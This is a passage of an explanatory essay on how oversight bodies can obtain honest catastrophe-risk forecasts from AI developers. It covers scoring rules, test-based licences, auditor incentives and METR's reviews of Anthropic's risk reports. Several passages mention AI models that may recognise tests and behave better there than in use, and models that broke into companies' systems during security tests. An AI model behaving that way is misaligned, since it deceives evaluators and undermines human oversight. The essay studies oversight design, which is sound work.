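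Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that compares forecasts with outcomes and is unlikely to fail someone who reports the true probabilities. His proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew how nature chose outcomes, even if randomly, could report the true probabilities and pass. A classical theorem about such games implies that the forecaster has a random strategy that does as well without this knowledge. Shmaya proved in 2008 that a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can manipulate essentially any test of this kind.

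*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) offers a theoretical solution. The forecaster must submit a complete theory before any data arrive, including what it would forecast after sequences of events that never happen. A true theory passes the test with probability one, while every random faking strategy fails on some sequences. But an ignorant forecaster who can list a finite number of ways the world might work can still make failure very unlikely under all of them.

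An informed rival is more useful. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes cross-calibration, a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks outcomes for each combination of the experts' forecasts. The paper reports that an ignorant expert passes only in exceptional cases when an informed one takes the test too. With 700 systems, a rival who correctly reported 0.2% for some and 3% for others would reveal that the developer's 1% forecasts covered two groups with very different risks. But the rival would need the developer's knowledge and the long record of harms.

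### Near misses and incident counts

The body could get a longer record by counting near misses, such as a monitoring program stopping an AI agent just before it deleted a hospital's files. If one near miss in a hundred turns into harm, a system with a 1% risk has about one near miss per deployment, and a system with a 3% risk has about three. The body could then tell the two systems apart after about three deployments instead of 260, with similar error rates.

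The developer would forecast the number of near misses and receive a penalty proportional to the squared error. Its expected penalty is lowest when it reports the average number it expects, so it has an incentive to report honestly, for the same reason as under the Brier rule.

Converting near misses into a risk is harder. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the one-in-a-hundred figure has to be estimated without a record of how often near misses lead to catastrophe. If the true figure were one in twenty, a system with one expected near miss would have a 5% risk rather than 1%.

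Developers also often control the incident record. A developer that expects three near misses can forecast one, win approval, and then log only one of the three that occur. Its false forecast then matches the record exactly, and a larger penalty for inaccuracy gives it more reason to leave the other two out. Customers and contractors may help hide incidents if they want the product to stay in use. The approving body can require automatic logs that the developer can't edit, or collect reports directly from users, but somebody still has to decide which events count as near misses. User reports also depend on how many people use a system and how closely they watch it.

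### Forecasting the body's own test

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against a signal that the decision maker holds. An oversight body could run a confidential test on each system, ask forecasters to predict the result, and pay them using a proper scoring rule. It would then combine the forecasts with the result to decide on approval. Because the test produces a result even if the body rejects the system, the body never has to deploy a dangerous system to keep forecasters honest.

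In their simulations, everyone receives a separate clue about one of two options, and each clue is right two thirds of the time. Forecasters estimate the chance that the decision maker's clue about the same option is favourable. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, a forecaster should answer 5/9 after a favourable clue and 4/9 after an unfavourable one, so the forecast reveals the forecaster's clue. Simulated agents that learned from these payments decided about as well as a statistical model that had all the clues.

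A common proxy also makes lying more expensive for a developer. Suppose that 10% of systems with a certain flaw cause harm and systems without it never do. The body's test flags 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. A developer who believes the risk is 1% should forecast a 17% chance of a flag, and one who believes it is 3% should forecast 31%. Under the Brier rule, K has to be about $5.1 billion to stop the second developer from forecasting 17%. That is still a lot to pay for a test forecast, but it is far less than the $250 billion needed when the body scored forecasts of harm.

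The proxy has to reflect the danger, not just the developer's preparation for the test. A developer that knows the test can train its system to pass, so a low forecast would be accurate even though the danger may remain. The body also has to know how the flaw relates to harm. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that forecasters care only about their scores. If forecasters also shared an interest in approval, that interest would distort their forecasts again.

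For a decision maker with no signal of its own, they suggest giving one adviser a share of the profits and using that adviser's clue as the proxy. The adviser must not make forecasts or collude with the forecasters. If the outcome will arrive too late for profit-sharing to work, the decision maker can instead get its proxy from two people whom it pays according to how well their reports match.

### Paying assessors to agree

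Peer prediction pays people for matching one another's reports, so it doesn't require observing an outcome. The simplest version fails because two testers can always get paid by calling every system "safe". A better version rewards agreement between reports on the same system and subtracts agreement between reports on different systems.

Suppose one system in ten has a flaw, and two testers who look will both find it. The body pays each tester $10,000 when their reports on a system match, and deducts $10,000 when the tester's report matches the other's report on a different, randomly chosen system. If the other tester is honest, a tester who finds a flaw can expect to earn $9,000 by reporting it and to lose $9,000 by hiding it. Honest testers average $1,800 per system, while testers who always say "safe" average $0.

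The two testers can earn more by colluding than by reporting honestly. If both say "flawed" for every system in the first half of the alphabet and "safe" for the rest, they average $5,000 per system without testing anything. The same problem arises more naturally when testers share a stake in the outcome. If two engineers both want a release and one hides a flaw, the other expects to earn $1,000 by hiding it too and to lose $1,000 by reporting it.

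The body could also ask for the underlying evidence. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) design a market in which traders submit evidence along with their bets. In their main example, traders bet on which language model is better at a task and submit test questions with answers as evidence. After a set number of submissions, the market chooses the winner at random, with better odds for the model that more of the evidence supports. Traders might therefore withhold questions that hurt the model they bet on. Hossain and colleagues design the payments so that traders can gain only a little by withholding evidence or misreporting their beliefs.

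That limit covers gains inside the market, so it wouldn't deter a developer whose approval is worth $100 million outside it. Hossain and colleagues also note that peer prediction's guarantees don't fully hold when the people who check evidence also trade. They propose having a language model check the evidence and letting anyone put up money to dispute its verdict.

### Licences that pay according to test results

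All these payments still depend on what someone reports. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) is part of a line of work that replaces calibration tests with a contract whose payments depend on outcomes. Whether forecasters accept the contract is used to infer what they know. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to drug approval, where the applicant pays for a trial and the results determine what it may sell.

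In their example, a trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. A company that knows its drug is ineffective should stay out if approval is worth $100 million, because a 5% chance of that is worth only $5 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, the chance is worth $50 million, and the company should run the trial and hope for luck. In general, bad applicants stay out if

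false-positive rate × value of approval ≤ fee

where the fee includes the cost of the test.

For an AI system, suppose that the body can run realistic trials, each with the same chance of failure as a full deployment has of causing harm. It charges $5 million in total and approves any system that gets through 299 trials without a failure. A system with a 1% risk has about a 5% chance of doing so. With approval worth $100 million, developers who know their own risk can expect the following:

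| Risk | Chance of passing | Expected gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | $69 million |
| 0.2% | 55% | $50 million |
| 0.5% | 22% | $17 million |
| 0.9% | 6.7% | $1.7 million |
| 1% | 5.0% | About zero |
| 3% | 0.01% | −$5 million |

Developers apply only if their risk is below 1%, so the body gets the self-selection it wanted without asking them for a probability. A penalty on realised harm would have to be $10 billion to have the same effect. The rule also still works fairly well if the body misjudges the stake. If approval is really worth $1 billion, developers apply at risks of up to about 1.8%, compared with up to 4.3% under the reserve rule with the same error.

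But the body also refuses many safe systems, including 45% of those with a 0.2% risk. If it ran 1,000 trials and allowed up to four failures, it would approve 95% of systems with a 0.2% risk and about 3% of those with a 1% risk. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Chen, Hossain and Chen (2025) study where to set the pass mark when applicants consider it in deciding whether to apply.

A licence's value can also grow with the evidence. Suppose the developer pays $5 million for a licence initially worth $5 million. Its value rises by a factor of 1/0.99 after each successful trial, perhaps because the body allows more users at each stage, and drops to zero after a failure. The licence is worth about $14 million after 100 successes and $101 million after 299. A developer with a 1% risk of failure in each trial expects to get back exactly its $5 million, whenever it plans to stop, while one with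 a higher risk expects to lose money.

If the licence's value divided by the fee averages at most one for every unacceptable product, statisticians call that ratio an e-value. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* that, when the body pays at the end, a contract deters bad applicants, whatever stopping strategy they use, if and only if this ratio averages at most one at every possible stopping point.

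Paying a developer along the way lowers the most it can earn, because the body can't take back earlier payments. An unacceptable system has at most a one-in-five chance of reaching five times its starting evidence, and at most a one-in-twenty chance of reaching twenty times. With a $5 million fee, the body could let the developer earn $10 million at the lower milestone and $60 million at the higher one. On average, an unacceptable system would then earn at most $2 million from the first payment and $3 million from the second, which together equal the fee. The developer gets some money early but can earn only $70 million, compared with $100 million if it waits until the higher milestone to be paid.

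How well test-based licences work depends heavily on the tests. To apply the same rule to a threshold of 0.01%, the body would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A computer can simulate that many conversations, but nobody can run 30,000 realistic attempts to cause a catastrophe. If a dangerous system behaves better in tests than in use, its developer may find the licence well worth the fee.

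### Which requirements a licence can enforce

Even a perfect test can't enforce every requirement. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a menu of licences can attract every compliant provider and deter every non-compliant one if and only if both every mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant and the non-compliant set includes its own boundary.

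A licence can fail to separate compliant providers from non-compliant ones. Suppose a regulator requires a failure rate below 1% in both English and Spanish, for a service that receives equal numbers of requests in each. System A fails on 1.8% of English requests and no Spanish ones, while system B fails on 1.8% of Spanish requests and no English ones, so neither complies. A provider that sends each request to A or B at random does comply, because its failure rate is 0.9% in both languages. But its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither A nor B would earn more than the licence fee, the mixture wouldn't either.

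The regulator must either treat the mixture as non-compliant, which also excludes some genuinely compliant providers, or replace the two limits with a single limit on a weighted average, which lets a system be bad in one language. Separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control usually have the same problem. A single limit on the probability of harm avoids it, because mixing systems that each have a risk of at least 1% can't bring the risk below 1%.

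In one of three experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose results mixed three forbidden patterns equally. A regulator who tested against each pattern separately granted the provider a profitable licence, but one who tested against every possible mixture did not.

Another experiment used image classifiers that tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so an ordinary classifier learned to rely on the background. With a fee of 15 and a maximum payment of 250, a classifier trained to avoid this shortcut eventually earned the maximum, while the ordinary one never recovered its fee. The result is encouraging, but the experiment's design partly produced it, because Singh and colleagues defined the forbidden set using an ordinary classifier mixed with random guessing. A real regulator may not have an example of the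 failure it wants to prevent.

In the remaining simulation, a system's rates of favourable predictions for two groups of people could differ by at most 0.6. The regulator used a measure that tended to overstate this gap. Non-compliant providers stayed out, but so did compliant ones with a gap of 0.5. Providers with a gap of 0.45 took part. An imperfect measure can therefore keep out bad systems but also deprive the public of some good ones.

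### Developers who would rather not know

Self-selection works only if developers know their own risk, and an approval process can give them a reason not to find out. Suppose nine systems in ten have a 0.2% risk, the tenth has a 3% risk, and a developer hasn't checked which kind its system is. It can honestly report the average, 0.48%, and win approval. Checking would give it a one-in-ten chance of losing a $100 million approval, an expected loss of $10 million, plus the cost of the tests. Checking would be worth $20 million to the public, because it would prevent a one-in-ten chance of a deployment that costs the public $200 million on average.

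Ordinary scores do little to change this. Under the Brier rule with K set at $1 million, a developer that knows which kind of system it has expects to score $71 more than one that doesn't.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper score that best rewards investigation when payments must stay within fixed limits. In the picture of the bowl-shaped curve, the best bowl for a single probability is a V with its tip at the probability everyone started with. With payments between zero and $1 million, one such rule for the example is:

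| Report | Payment if no harm occurs | Payment if harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below 0.48% | $502,400 | $0 |
| Risk above 0.48% | $497,600 | $1 million |

A forecaster who doesn't investigate expects $500,000 from either report. One who investigates expects about $2,500 more, which is 36 times the gain from investigating under the Brier rule. Li and colleagues prove that in other cases the Brier rule can be arbitrarily far from the best rule. Like the rule Liu and Saona found for risk-averse forecasters, the V-shaped rule doesn't reveal how far the risk is from the starting figure. The forecaster also earns more if harm follows a warning, so the rule suits an outside assessor better than a developer who could let the harm happen.

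If a safety body averages a separate score for each of n harms, the reward for investigating can shrink in proportion to 1/n. Li and colleagues show that it is often much better to let the forecaster investigate all the harms and then choose which one is scored. If a safety body did this, the forecaster's payment wouldn't depend on its forecasts for the harms it didn't choose.

These rewards are all far smaller than the $10 million the developer expects to lose by checking. Under the V-shaped rule, payments would have to range up to about $4 billion to match it. The body could cancel the approval stake, or make the developer pay $10 billion for harm, so that checking would save it the same $20 million that it saves the public. A simpler remedy is to refuse any system that hasn't gone through prescribed tests. The developer then has a nine-in-ten chance of approval if it tests and none if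 it doesn't, so it would pay up to $90 million for testing. If the tests cost more than a good project can bear, the body can pay part of the bill. Chugg and colleagues say Artola Velasco and others have studied this arrangement for applicants who don't yet know whether their product works.

Some ignorance will remain after any practical amount of testing. A developer may honestly believe only that the risk is between 0.1% and 3%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that an ordinary score can't give the developer a strict incentive to report that range, because the developer has no single belief with which to compare the possible reports. They propose that the body announce several ways to turn a range into one number, such as taking the average or the worst case, and choose one at random when it scores the forecast. The range then has to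 be right for each method. But a developer that wants approval would still report a range that leaves out the 3%.

Prescribed tests also let the developer choose some of what it reveals. It can try several versions of a system in private, submit whichever passes, and never look for dangers outside the prescribed list. To prevent this, the body has to see every test run, including the abandoned ones, or have someone else do the testing.

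## Assessors without a stake in approval

An outside assessor who does the testing can also supply the probability. If the assessor gains nothing from approval, it has no reason to understate the risk, so the oversight body doesn't have to outweigh or cancel a $100 million stake. The assessor then does best by forecasting honestly under any strictly proper score, even with K at $1 million. The body still has to keep the assessor from profiting when a refusal leaves its forecast unscored, for example by paying the $9,900 fee for each scored forecast.

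### What an outsider doesn't know

The main drawback is the loss of information that only developers have. In the earlier example, nine systems in ten have a 0.2% risk and the tenth has a 3% risk. If only the developers can tell them apart, an honest assessor reports 0.48% for every system, and the body approves them all. With the same benefits and losses as before, the public gains $52 million per application on average, compared with $72 million if the body refused the dangerous systems.

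With a test that flags 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones, the assessor reports a risk of about 1.5% after a flag, which leads to refusal, and about 0.27% otherwise. The average gain rises to about $61 million, so even a fairly good test recovers less than half of what the public loses when nobody uses the developer's knowledge.

The body can require developers to hand over their evidence. An assessor who knows a test took place can treat a missing result as a bad one, which gives developers with good results a reason to show them. The assessor can't do this for a test they don't know about.

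An assessor with no stake is also hard to find. Suppose the developer chooses the assessor, and a passing report would bring the assessor $5 million in future work. Under the Brier rule, K would have to be $12.5 billion to stop an assessor who believes the risk is 3% from reporting 1%. An assessor can also have a stake in refusal. Suppose it would lose $1 million worth of reputation if a system it approved caused harm, but nobody would learn that it had blocked a safe one. If it believes the risk is 0.5%, approval costs it $5,000 on average, whereas reporting just over 1% to block approval costs it only about $25 in expected score at a K of $1 million.

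### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution audit by an auditor they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement.

The old system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the firm's licence for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were presumably reporting some measurements they had not taken.

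The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants followed new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are known as back-checks.
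4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Here is what they found for particulates, a common air pollutant, where "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it:

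| Share of readings just under the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit, as the theory predicts when any reading under the limit passes. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

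Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, so the change can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the scheme. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the back-checks, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. To explain this pattern, Duflo and colleagues point to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was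 under one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

Because the researchers introduced the rules as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but this comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depends on the others. If auditors aren't randomly assigned to plants, they still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and a plant can secretly pay for a false report if there are no back-checks.

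The highest and lowest pay differed by only about $350 per audit. Small payments for accuracy can probably work once the assessor has little to gain from a false report, whereas a developer scored on accuracy could still gain the full value of approval from a false forecast. The whole reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, although Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. They also warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

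Back-checks work because a second person can measure the same pollution, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. An oversight body could still choose and pay AI assessors in the same way, and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. This would check only the evidence for the probability, not the probability itself.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit ratings are closer to a developer's risk estimate, because they are judgements about whether a borrower will default. Borrowers commonly choose and pay the agency that rates their debt. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

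Another study from the same year, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single agency. The surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was more involved in winning business. The difference between the two teams' assessments also predicted later downgrades. An agency can therefore have a more accurate assessment internally and still publish the less accurate one.

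Reformers have mostly let borrowers keep choosing their own rating agency. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which makes it harder for a borrower to withhold payment over a rating it dislikes, but the borrower can still choose another agency next time. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some new securities, but the final law only required the securities regulator to study the idea. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assignment was worth trying, though a regulator can't back-check ratings within a couple of weeks because they take years to prove right or wrong.

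### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No system assigns assessors to AI developers. The best-documented outside reviews are METR's reviews of Anthropic, which has invited them and can stop doing so.

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, points out that the company's rating of misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

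Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not change their conclusions.

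Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training against misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Their judgement rests partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

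An assessor's reasons matter because two assessors can agree on the current model's risk and disagree sharply about the next one's. Suppose a catastrophe requires harmful goals, enough capability to act on them, and a failure of the company's safeguards. One assessor puts each at 10%, which multiplies to 0.1%. Another puts harmful goals and failed safeguards at 50% each but sufficient capability at only 0.4%, which also gives 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable enough and the other probabilities stay the same, the first estimate rises to 1% and the second to 25%.

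METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

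### More access and less public evidence

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was expanding METR's access, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access* (Akinai, 2026). Six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team could. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

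Two other assessments show how the terms varied. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, relying mainly on information from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed in November, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Assessment | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
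|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Research speed-up, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

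Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that the evaluator METR has too few staff and isn't independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify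 many of METR's staff from reviewing Anthropic.

METR was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.1, which removes the most obvious reason to please a client. An evaluator that depends on access could still lose it by giving a harsh verdict, but METR published its criticism of the February report and Anthropic later gave it more access. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority, because METR can only publish its views, while a bank supervisor can impose requirements. A body that wanted the protection of the Gujarat rules would choose the evaluator itself, pay it from a common fund, and make access a condition of approval.

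### What a reviewer can check about a probability

An outside reviewer can repeat some of the measurements behind an estimate. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used evidence from Anthropic along with its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete. Repeating measurements is the closest thing to a back-check, and it works best for claims about capability. It is less useful for claims about behaviour, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave just as well when somebody else runs the test.

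Preparing for an outside review can also uncover evidence that the developer missed. After its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were later gathering material to share with METR, an outside reviewer, when they came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Nobody appears to have hidden the missed transcripts, so an incentive for honesty wouldn't have uncovered them.

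The reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did with the February report, but can't establish that the right probability was 1% rather than 3%, or that the developer privately believed 3%. Even agreement on a verbal rating means little, because the reviewer may take "low" to mean 0.1% while the developer takes it to mean 3%.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to concentrate on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The November redactions show how much a developer's commercial secrets can limit what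 evaluators publish.

If the evidence must stay secret, the oversight body could give two teams the same access and ask each for a numerical probability before either sees the other's. If one team reports 0.3% and the other 4%, the body learns that the estimate depends heavily on judgement, which it could not have learned from a single report of "low". Two similar numbers would be less informative if both teams had the same training and friends, or relied on the same company briefing.

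### Safety teams inside the company

A company's own safety staff usually know more than an outside reviewer, but their pay and careers often depend on releases. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of the company's shares, which would rise by 1%, or $20,000, after a release. If the engineer's forecast decided the release, K would have to be about $1.5 million under the logarithmic rule to stop them from reporting a 1% risk of harm when they believe it is 3%. An honest engineer who reported 3% would then owe about $5 million if harm occurred. Paying safety staff a salary instead of shares would be more practical, although it wouldn't protect them from a manager who decides on promotions and wants the product released.

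A separate reporting line deals with part of that problem. If the head of safety reports to the board, the head of the product can't soften the estimate before the directors see it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general preserved a safety committee with the power to halt releases. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board. But the nonprofit owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so the committee still belongs to an organisation that gains from successful products.

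Companies can also have different people write and review an assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low. Anthropic published the report with a review by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. It also published METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), whose reviewers had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts. An internal reviewer may catch weak arguments that the writers have stopped noticing, but works for the same company and probably holds similar shares in it.

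Staff who disagree with an official risk estimate need protection to say so. California's SB 53 forbids companies from punishing safety employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with their directors every quarter. These rules suit an employee who has found a hidden danger, but they may do less for one who thinks the official 1% should be 3%, because a difference in judgement may not count as a specific danger.

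A company could routinely bring out such disagreements by choosing 20 technical employees at random and asking each, in confidence, for the probability of a defined harm. If the official estimate of 1% matched the median staff estimate, there would be only about a 2% chance that 15 or more of them would give a higher figure. The board would see such a result before the release, whereas it would need outcomes from about 260 comparable deployments to detect the same threefold understatement. The board would still not know who was right, but it could ask why the official estimate was lower.

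Separate forecasts also reduce each person's stake. If the board acted on the median forecast, and the engineer with $20,000 to gain saw a one-in-twenty chance that their own answer would change the decision, lying would gain them $1,000 on average. K could then be about $76,000 instead of $1.5 million.

Staff forecasts can be compared with a company's official one only if both answer the same question. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate by Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the 2025 report, given after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. His estimate covered all AI over the next decade, and he also considered current models low-risk, so it can be consistent with the company's official rating of "low". To make the forecasts comparable, a company would have to specify the system, the harm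 and the period in advance. It would also have to keep the answers, which a court might one day read, and a company that fears this may prefer not to ask.
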